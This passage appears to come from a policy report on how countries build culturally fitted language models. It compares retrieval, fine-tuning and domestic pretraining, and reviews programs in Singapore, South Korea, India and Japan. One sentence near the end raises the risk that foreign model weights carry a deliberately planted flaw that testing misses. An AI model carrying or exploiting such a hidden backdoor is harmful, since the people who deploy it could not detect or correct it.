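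An embedding model that saw little Kinyarwanda in training may produce vectors that capture little of a text's meaning. *KinyaColBERT* (Nzeyimana and Rubungo, 2025) found that poor coverage of the language and poor word splitting were the main obstacles to accurate retrieval in Kinyarwanda. The paper's retrieval model, built for Kinyarwanda, beat leading commercial embedding services on a test about farming. A country may therefore need its own retrieval model even if it uses a language model from abroad, though building one is a far smaller project than pretraining a language model.

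The operator can also use keyword search. The common method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It needs no training, but it works less well in languages such as Turkish, where one word takes many forms. *Ev* means "house" and *evlerimizden* means "from our houses", and a simple keyword search treats them as unrelated. *RAGSmith* (2025) lists this problem along with small, noisy collections and embedding models that do not cover the language. Stronger systems check the passages again after retrieving them. *RING* (2026), for example, tests versions that fetch ten passages and have another model choose the best three.

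Finally, the language model reads the question and the passages and writes an answer. If the search returned a neighboring district's rule, the answer could cite a real regulation and still be wrong. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) says that a model given the wrong passage "will faithfully quote the wrong passage". The model can also misread the right passage, for instance by missing the exception for heirs abroad. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) notes that several earlier legal question-answering systems never checked whether the answer matched the statute.

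### Web search and a curated collection

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared a curated collection with web search as sources of cultural information. The collection had about 468,000 short texts, including summaries of Wikipedia articles, names of dishes and landmarks, customs that people had described on TikTok and Reddit, and a list of national stereotypes. The team tested the collection with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. Only Gemini could also search the web, through Google's own service.

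Web search significantly raised Gemini's accuracy on everyday facts about ten countries (from BLEnD) and on the etiquette scenes in NormAd. On questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60% to 74% with web search, but only to 63% with the best version of the curated collection. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid on its own but correctly chose the Ethiopian Coffee club with web search.

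The collection helped in some cases, but even its best version did not significantly beat the models alone on everyday facts across the three models combined. It lacked many of the facts needed, and passages often matched the country but not the situation, or the situation but not the country. About a fifth of the Wikipedia entries and a quarter of the social media entries concerned the United States. Passages sometimes helped without containing the answer. For example, one about Ethiopian sport in general led a model to the correct answer, the Coffee club, perhaps by steering it away from foreign teams.

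Web search made stereotyping worse. In this test, the model reads that a person is, say, "a fighter" and either chooses among four nationalities or says it is unsure, which is the only correct answer. Gemini alone did better than any other combination, but with web search it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often, probably because a search for which nationality is "a fighter" tends to find pages that name one. The curated collection did not have this effect overall, although it contained thousands of stereotypes. Each one began with words such as "One stereotype of Japanese is", which may have worked as a warning.

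For the human ratings, Gemini wrote short stories set in each of the ten countries, such as one about people of different ages eating together in Mexico. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Neither kind of retrieval made a significant difference, although the study had enough ratings to detect a modest one. Retrieval added specific dishes and games to the Mexican stories. But web search sometimes led Gemini to summarize the subject instead of telling a story, and raters marked those answers down. A better prompt might fix that. The models were also small, and all the tests were in English.

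### Local law, customs and minority cultures

Retrieval works better when the collection covers the subject of the questions. Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026), in *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*, built a collection from 151 Indonesian journals in fields such as anthropology and linguistics. They used a language model to extract statements about Indonesian culture and leave out material such as statistical methods and the journal authors' opinions, which reduced the text from 212 million tokens to 15 million.

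They then tested seven models made for Southeast Asian languages on 2,429 multiple-choice questions about customs in eleven provinces. Adding 20 retrieved passages raised every model's score by 3 to 10 points. The best model's score rose from 75.4% to 79.3%, and to 81.4% when the collection also included Indonesian Wikipedia. These models had already learned from Southeast Asian text, so retrieval added to that training rather than replacing it. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter base model with retrieval (74.5%) beat a related 20-billion-parameter model without it (72.1%).

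Each model first wrote a made-up answer, and the system searched the collection for passages similar to that answer rather than to the question. The made-up answer only has to resemble text that would contain the real one, so it can be wrong. This method raised most models' scores by up to two points.

The source of the statements seems to matter. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) tested prompts containing cultural statements that language models had generated themselves. The best version raised scores on Indonesian and Arabic tests by only 1.2 points on average. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model probably gains more from new documents than from restatements of what it already knows.

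Retrieval suits legal questions because, as *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) argues, a legal answer should rest on authorities that a reader can inspect and cite. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that uses BM25 to search a digital archive of Nepali court decisions. The system produced an answer 92% of the time. Human reviewers judged 84% of its answers truthful, but only 74% were grounded in the retrieved text. The system could be useful to a lawyer who will read the cited cases, but relying on its answers without reading them is risky.

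Developers have also used retrieval for minority communities. Kartiyasa and colleagues mention a 2025 mental health chatbot for Aboriginal mothers in Australia that draws on Indigenous health information. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested models with an archive of Taiwan's Hakka culture, built from historical records, oral histories and other sources. Retrieval clearly improved answers that required recalling, explaining or analyzing facts. But the models remained weak at creative tasks, such as designing a media project to promote Hakka culture. This fits the ratings of Gemini's stories, where more facts did not make the writing seem more local.

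### Retrieval or training on the same text

A country with a good archive could also train a model on it. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares training with retrieval, using Wikipedia's accounts of 2024 events that were too recent to be in the models' original training data. Each question required combining several facts, and guessing would score 25%.

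| Model | No new information | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 33% | 39% | 75% | 88% |

Continued pretraining raised scores by only four to seven points, while retrieval more than doubled them. Supervised fine-tuning did best, but its score probably overstates what it can do. One language model generated the training questions and another generated the test questions from the same passages, so many test questions may have covered facts the fine-tuned model had just been trained on.

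The continued pretraining was also limited. The team used LoRA on a small part of each model, and the corpus was tiny compared with the 200 billion tokens behind Qwen3 Swallow's gains on Japanese knowledge. But many countries' archives are also small. All the text from Kartiyasa and colleagues' journals amounts to about 0.004% of the 5 trillion tokens in PARAM-1's main pretraining phase. A model might learn little from text that makes up so little of its training data, but a search can still find a single page of it.

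*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) summarizes earlier research with similar results. One study found that retrieval consistently beat further training on raw text. Another found that retrieval's advantage over fine-tuning was especially large for less popular Wikipedia topics. Village customs are probably more like these topics than world capitals are. On agricultural data, combining retrieval with fine-tuning worked best.

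Retrieval is also much easier to keep current. If the Rwandan district changes its deadline, staff can replace one document the same day, while a model trained on the old deadline may keep repeating it.

### Retrieving survey answers

Retrieval can also supply evidence of what people value. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) turned the World Values Survey answers of about 97,000 people into short written profiles. To predict how someone would answer a different survey, the system finds profiles of people with similar traits, such as age, religion and education, and gives the model the three best matches. For example, to predict whether a young, educated city-dweller thinks the Chinese government should interfere in how many children people have, it might retrieve profiles of other young, educated city-dwellers.

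Seo and colleagues reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement and counted how often the model predicted it. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Survey | Question only | With the person's background | With background and similar profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 56% | 57% | 60% |
| United States | 60% | 76% | 78% |
| China | 40% | 48% | 54% |
| India | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Latin America | 42% | 47% | 50% |
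| Africa | 39% | 56% | 60% |

Retrieval did better than a description of the person in every region, with the largest gain in India. Gemini 1.5 Flash had similar results, except that its score for Latin America fell slightly. But random guessing would be right half the time, so the results for China and Latin America are poor even with retrieval. Always choosing the more common answer to each question might do better than random guessing, but Seo and colleagues do not report that baseline.

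In this task the model also portrays a particular person, so its own judgments on marriage or alcohol might not change when nobody asks it to play a role. An operator could instead retrieve survey results so that the model can tell a user, accurately and without taking a side, that most Indians disapprove of drinking and some do not. Matching users to people of the same religion and class would require the users' personal details and could stereotype them. Seo and colleagues warn about both profiling and bias.

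### When nothing prompts a search

A search based on a user's words finds text that resembles them. A teacher who asks for help planning a parents' meeting may not mention Ramadan, so the search may not find the ministry's guidance on food during the fast. The model always receives the rules in its system prompt, but a ministry cannot fit its whole archive there. The model can search for the right guidance only if its training or instructions enable it to recognize that the date matters.

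Models often report high confidence in wrong answers. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 language groups. Even when most of the models reported more than 90% confidence, only 20% to 50% of their answers were right. A model that searches only when its reported confidence is low would skip many of the searches it needs.

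A model must recognize what an image or video shows, such as a ritual object, before it can look it up. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) reports that web search raised GPT-5's score on questions about videos from different cultures only from 42.2 to 44.8, and attributes the small gain to the difficulty of recognizing cultural things on screen.

Retrieved text can also affect answers to unrelated questions. *CrossCult-KIBench* (2026) tested ways of adding knowledge about one culture to models that interpret images, using English, Chinese and Arabic scenarios. Retrieval and direct editing of the model often improved answers about the intended culture but made answers about others worse. That would be a serious fault in a country like India, where a passage about one community's weddings should not affect advice to another community.

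Humor and tone are harder still to teach through retrieval. A model that has read an explanation of why a joke is funny will not necessarily tell a good one. The same goes for knowing how many times to refuse a second helping before accepting it. People usually learn such things from many examples, so training is the more promising method, although none of these experiments compared it with retrieval on humor.

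### Assistants with built-in search

Current assistants can search the web, so a government should compare its national model with a foreign assistant that has search turned on. A domestic developer gains little advantage from knowing a fact that any search engine can find.

However, what a model learned in training still matters when it can search. When Chen and colleagues gave models results from a standard web search, GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-lite gained four to five points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. (This test must have used harder questions or stricter scoring, because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39% in the main test.) Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the facts are on poorly indexed local sites and that models sometimes fail to use the search results.

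Another result suggests that language was part of the problem. Direct answers to questions in their original languages scored 21.1. Translating the questions into English raised the score to 25.5, nearly as much as adding web search did (25.9), and doing both gave no further gain. The models may have learned some of the answers but failed to produce them in the local language, as in the Arabic tests.

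Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 68% of Chen and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those gaps are larger than any gain from search, so the knowledge in a model's weights still matters a lot. But that knowledge did not have to come from domestic pretraining. Even on the Chinese questions, Gemini narrowly beat the best Chinese model, 56.8 to 55.7, although Gemini also served as the judge, which may have helped it.

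Some evidence from much smaller models supports the other side. On the 84 French questions, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 11 correctly (13.1%), while a Qwen model of the same size answered three (3.6%). Local training may also help a model use what it finds, since Typhoon-S did better than the original Qwen when both could search Wikipedia.

Chen and colleagues apparently gave every model one set of search results. An assistant that can read the results, rephrase its question and search again might do much better, particularly if it can search a good local collection. The small Qwen model that learned to search Thai legal documents improved far more than Chen and colleagues' models.

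Built-in search also makes a country depend on whoever runs the search engine and ranks its results. Where the government controls the press, searches in the local language may return mostly official accounts, so a foreign model could repeat the state's position even if its training data contained little of it.

### The collection as a national asset

When a better model comes out, an operator can connect an existing collection of local documents to it right away, and needs to compute new vectors only if the embedding model changes. A developer has to repeat any continued pretraining on the new model.

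Much of this material is hard to replace with English sources already online. When Chen and colleagues checked their 913 non-English questions, they found direct evidence in English for only 43. Public institutions hold much of what is missing, including court decisions, museum records, parliamentary debates and decades of radio and television. Turning these records into usable text takes work. Kartiyasa and colleagues had to label the layout of 500 journal pages by hand so their software could separate the main text from captions and tables. Broadcasts need transcripts, and speech recognition may be poor in the languages where the recordings are most valuable.

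Owning an archive does not always give an institution the right to use it for retrieval. Kartiyasa and colleagues collected only journals with Creative Commons licenses, some of which forbid commercial use, so a company selling an assistant could not freely copy their whole collection. A public broadcaster may own a recording but not the song in it. Public court records may contain details of a divorce or an illness that nobody expected a chatbot to repeat.

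Consent is harder when the knowledge belongs to a community. A family might happily record a recipe for a local archive but object to a foreign company training on it, and some communities restrict who may hear certain stories or learn certain remedies. Such limits are easier to enforce with retrieval than with training, because an archive can restrict who searches a document and delete it if the family changes its mind. Removing one family's contribution from a model's weights is much harder.

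A government also has to decide whether to publish its collection. If it does, foreign companies can train on the text without paying. If it keeps the text private, it can charge for access or reserve the text for domestic developers, but citizens who use foreign assistants won't benefit from it. If the aim is cultural fit, publishing is probably the better choice for documents without privacy or consent problems, since it would improve the foreign models that many people already use.

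## What each route costs and what countries chose

Training a language model takes roughly

C = 6 × *N* × *D*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes about four more.

The table applies this rule to a model with 8 billion parameters. It assumes that one GPU rents for $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in a well-run training job.

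| Route | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1 million |
| Continued pretraining | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 3,300 | $6,700 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 | $7 |

Continued pretraining takes 1/150 as much computation as pretraining, and fine-tuning takes 1/150,000 as much. A full post-training recipe costs more than the last row shows, partly because the model also has to write answers during training. Typhoon-S needed eight GPUs for about two days, or roughly $770 at the same GPU price.

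Prompting and retrieval don't require training the main model, but the operator pays for the extra text in every request. Reading a token takes about 2 × *N* operations. If a retrieval system adds 3,000 tokens to each question, processing them for 100 million questions takes as much computation as continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens. A service with a million questions a day would reach that total in 100 days. The computation would cost about $6,700, so computing cost is rarely a good reason to choose one approach over the other.

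### What the extra computation buys

Qwen3 Swallow's smallest model gained 4.6 points on a test of knowledge about Japan after training on an additional 200 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, that training cost about $13,000. Training a model from scratch costs far more, and to justify the expense on cultural grounds, the model would need to beat the adapted one. In the closest comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained in Japan and an adapted Llama both scored 87%.

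Takase and Honda argue that training on the local text takes the same amount of compute on either route. A billion Japanese tokens take 6 × *N* × 10⁹ operations for a model with *N* parameters, whether it is trained from scratch or adapted from an existing model. Most of the extra compute needed to train from scratch goes toward general ability.

These scores measure knowledge. The cheapest experiments that changed models' answers to questions about values used fine-tuning or preference optimization, and no comparable result shows what pretraining from scratch would add.

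### Data, people and repeated work

The formula leaves out labor, which can cost much more than the computing needed for adaptation. A fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens is about 200,000 examples of 500 tokens each. If local staff earned $10 an hour and spent 20 minutes writing each example, the set would cost about $670,000 to write, compared with $7 for the computing.

Developers therefore have models write most of the data. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* describes post-training on about 8 million pairs of questions and answers, too many to write by hand. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*, the company adapted a Mistral model using prompts from public datasets. It translated about a third of them into Indian languages, using translation models that language experts had helped to train, and had other companies' models answer all the prompts. It then used a Llama model to pick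 out the prompts whose answers should reflect Indian life, about 5% of the total, and regenerated those answers with instructions to do so.

Answers borrowed from another model need checking. About 0.5% of those Sarvam AI borrowed showed political or similar bias, including a reply to a question about American redistricting that instead praised the Chinese government's commitment to non-interference. Sarvam AI replaced the biased answers, partly by using R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1.

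Local source material is expensive too. When South Korea began its national model contest, it offered each of five teams 2.8 billion won for data. It also offered them a shared collection worth 10 billion won and broadcast video worth 20 billion (Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*). The total is 44 billion won, or about $33 million. An adapted model could learn from the same material, so this is a cost of cultural fit on either route.

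Testing the model by paying 500 citizens $15 an hour to judge its answers for two hours would cost another $15,000, more than twice the computing bill for continued pretraining in the table. A developer has to repeat the training and testing whenever it adopts a better base model, although it can reuse the data. Even so, a country that repeated the continued pretraining twice a year would take 75 years to use as much computation as one pretraining run from scratch. Models trained from scratch also go out of date, and replacing one means paying for pretraining again.

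The $1 million estimate for pretraining is low for a real program because it excludes staff, failed runs and experiments. Ahn Se-jun (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* that each team in the current round of the Korean contest receives GPUs that would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months. Most of that spending pays for general ability, so only part of it is the price of cultural fit.

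### Singapore's changes of base model

AI Singapore, a national research program, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It pretrained the first version from scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but has built its later language models on foreign ones. For the third version, according to the paper *SEA-LION*, it trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B further on 200 billion tokens of English, code and Southeast Asian languages. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Switzerland's Apertus as the base models in use.

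*Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (TechNode, November 2025) reported that the newest version of AI Singapore's Southeast Asian model was based on Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and the Southeast Asian version was trained on another 100 billion, or 1/360 as many. The headline exaggerates the switch, since AI Singapore was already using Google's Gemma as well as Meta's Llama.

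Version 4.5 involved even less training. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes only post-training, on a newer Qwen model with its original tokenizer. Newer base models may already handle the region's languages well enough that continued pretraining adds little. The modest gains from adapting Qwen3 to Japanese also suggest this.

William Tjhi, head of artificial intelligence at AI Singapore, accepts much of the cultural argument for national models. He says in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that models from the American West Coast and China "reflect those worldviews" because of their training data. His team still chose to adapt Gemma, whose tokenizer he praised for handling the region's languages well. Leslie Teo, AI Singapore's senior director of AI products, told Computer Weekly that working with Alibaba would help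 provide AI that is "open, affordable and locally relevant".

AI Singapore and Qatar's Fanar project both now adapt foreign models. Their choice is useful evidence because each had also tried training from scratch. But AI Singapore's first models were small and old, so its decision to abandon them is weak evidence of what a large model trained from scratch could do today. Singapore is also building for a whole region, which has no single set of national values to reproduce.

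The published results do not establish whether the models fit the region's cultures. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* reports that the Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a Southeast Asian test suite. AI Singapore evaluated its own model, and an overall rank cannot show whether Thai or Filipino users would agree with the model's judgments.

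### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

South Korea made domestic pretraining a condition of support. In August 2025 the government chose five consortia to build models with domestic technology and promised them a combined 200 billion won, about $150 million (*5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, The Korea Times, 2025). The teams were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

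The contest excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models, however well they performed. The science ministry allowed open-source designs but required teams to train the weights from scratch. In January 2026, the contest eliminated Naver Cloud, whose model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that a language model can process. Asia Business Daily reports that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone, and that Naver said it had its own encoder.

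The decision makes sense as a test of technological independence, but it had almost nothing to do with culture, because the origin of a model's image encoder has little effect on how the model answers questions about marriage or Dokdo. Chae and colleagues had found that an earlier Naver model scored far higher than the largest French and Chinese models on Korean questions.

In Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defends the from-scratch rule because the models are meant for core national infrastructure. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University replies that a country need not insist on training from scratch if it has the right to modify and run a model independently. His view seems correct for most school and office assistants, though it does not address the risk of hidden flaws in weights trained by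 others.

The scoring also gave culture little weight. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*, sets out the 100 points available in the second round, which ended in August 2026:

| Part of the evaluation | Points |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' international benchmark index | 25 |
| National benchmark | 15 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 |

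The national benchmark covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions, but had no separate category for cultural values. The four teams averaged 13.05 of 15 points on it and 9.48 of 25 on the international index, so they had more to gain from improving general ability than from improving their Korean. The public's ratings were the part most likely to reflect how ordinary Koreans felt about the answers, but the ministry said they did not affect which teams advanced.

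Some Korean experts have criticized relying on global benchmarks to evaluate sovereign models. In Seo Hyo-bin's *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (2026), Choi Byung-ho of Korea University says that a sovereign model should suit Korea's manufacturing, language, culture and security needs, and that global benchmarks cannot adequately test whether it does. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warns that giving an international index too much weight would direct the national budget toward scoring well on a foreign leaderboard.

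The government has since added a more ambitious project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won in a model meant to compete with leading Chinese open-source models. The existing contest will continue but focus more on industrial and other practical uses.

### Sarvam and Shisa

Sarvam AI moved in the opposite direction from Singapore. It adapted a Mistral model into Sarvam-M, which raised accuracy on MILU, a test based on Indian exams, from 59% to 75% in Indian languages and from 78% to 83% in English. The much larger gain in Indian languages suggests that the model mainly got better at using those languages. But Agarwal and colleagues found that Sarvam-M did worse than the original Mistral model on Indian etiquette.

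Sarvam AI then trained models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch. The company says it did this to control data quality and every stage of training, and calls such control "a core requirement for a sovereign stack". Founder Pratyush Kumar says in Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) that everything the company has built is "from scratch, with no data dependency". This claim is too strong, because Sarvam-M started from Mistral's weights and the company took fine-tuning prompts for the new models from open datasets.

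The larger model took less computation to train than its size suggests. It uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), and it trained on 12 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.2 × 10¹³, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations, the same as the pretraining example in the table. A startup can now pretrain a useful model if a government lends it the computers, as India did. Computing cost alone is therefore a weaker argument against domestic pretraining than it used to be, at least for models well short of the frontier.

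Artificial Analysis scored Sarvam-M at 8 on its general intelligence index, the 30-billion-parameter model at 12 and the 105-billion-parameter model at 18. The two newer models were trained from scratch, but they also differ from Sarvam-M in size, data and post-training, so the increase does not show the benefit of starting from scratch. Sarvam AI tested performance in Indian languages with 110 English prompts on general conversation, science, mathematics and coding, translated into 22 languages. The 105-billion-parameter model won about 90% of comparisons with other models, but the comparisons assessed qualities such as fluency and usefulness rather than values. Giving the new models the tests that Agarwal and colleagues gave Sarvam-M would be a much better check of the claim about cultural fit.

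Japan's Shisa project shows that a small team can adapt a very large model. Leonard Lin and Adam Lensenmayer led the training of Shisa V2 405B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By the formula, fine-tuning a model that large on 100 million tokens takes about 1/3,000 as much computation as pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model. But the formula doesn't account for memory. According to Willison's *Shisa V2 405B*, the team reported that the model "barely fit within the H100's memory limits" even after many optimizations.

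The Shisa team gives cultural diversity as one reason to develop AI in Japan, along with privacy, security and independence. It regards open-source models as the only realistic way to achieve sovereignty. The team reports that its model beat GPT-4 on its own set of tests and roughly matched GPT-4o on a test of Japanese conversation, but neither result measures agreement with Japanese values. It also published 180,000 training records that anyone can use to improve another model's Japanese, so its work can remain useful after the Llama model it started from is replaced.

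### Reasons other than culture

Assured access is the strongest reason for a country to pretrain its own model. SemiAnalysis' *Korea's Trillion Dollar Sovereign* argues that an owner can fully remove the risk of losing access only by pretraining the model itself and running it on its own GPUs. A foreign company cannot switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but it can keep the next version closed. A country that knows how to pretrain could then train its own model instead.

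Licensing is a weaker reason to pretrain domestically. South Korea's contest requires entrants to control their models without outside license restrictions (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026)). Shisa's largest model is subject to Meta's Llama license, which sets conditions on use. But Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on a Mistral model with an Apache 2.0 license, which permits almost any use, so a country can often avoid such restrictions by choosing a base model with a more permissive license.

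Security is a stronger argument for domestic pretraining, because a developer who starts from foreign weights usually cannot inspect the data behind them, and testing might miss a deliberately planted flaw. The risk matters more for a model that helps run a power grid than for one that helps students write essays. Domestic training reduces this risk but does not remove it, since domestic developers also use web text that outsiders wrote.

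A tokenizer designed for local languages can save money for as long as a service runs. Sarvam AI's tokenizer covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages, and the company says its 30-billion-parameter model can generate Indian-language text up to ten times as fast as a Qwen3 model on the same hardware. Part of that speedup comes from other engineering work. Developers can also change the tokenizer of a foreign model.

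Pretraining also builds skills. South Korea's ministry says its contest is meant to develop the country's AI companies, not just rank them. Adapting a very large model also teaches a team a good deal, but not how to assemble trillions of tokens or design a model. If a country decides to pretrain for one of these reasons, it can include local text at little extra cost. Better cultural knowledge would then be a side benefit that doesn't have to justify the whole program.

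### Subsidies and dependence on American suppliers

Domestic pretraining can replace dependence on a foreign model with dependence on foreign chips. In South Korea's new project, 3.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion won will go toward 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the other 800 billion toward training data. Adapting an existing model takes far less computation, so a country should need fewer of these chips.

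For Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) wrote *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a review of what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI sell to governments as sovereignty. These products can give a country more control over where its data goes and who runs its computers. But they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the sellers, and sometimes deepen it. For example, a country that builds everything around Nvidia's hardware may have to rewrite much of its code to switch to another chipmaker.

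The report also finds that most local developers adapt American open-weight models. Stanford HAI has received money from four of the five companies, and James Landay, one of the researchers, consults for Google. The advice that governments should accept some dependence suits the companies, though these financial ties do not obviously explain the criticism of their products.

National programs' choices are weak evidence about cultural fit because subsidies and prestige also influence them. The Korean contest did not allow adapted models, so a team could not have entered one even if it thought it would serve Koreans better. Sarvam AI had government computers to train on. South Korea also wants to rank among the world's top three countries in AI, which gives it a reason to build its own model even if a foreign one would fit just as well. Low-cost programs can have commercial motives too. Votee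 AI, a Hong Kong company, told Gordon that it trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000, and that figure helps it sell to governments that cannot afford more.

*Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tabassi, 2026) warns that such programs can protect local companies from competition or leave governments with duplicate or stranded investments. South Korea may soon face the second problem. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the contest will choose its two finalists in February 2027 and that the much larger frontier program will begin the following month. The government has not yet said clearly how it will divide the work between the two programs.
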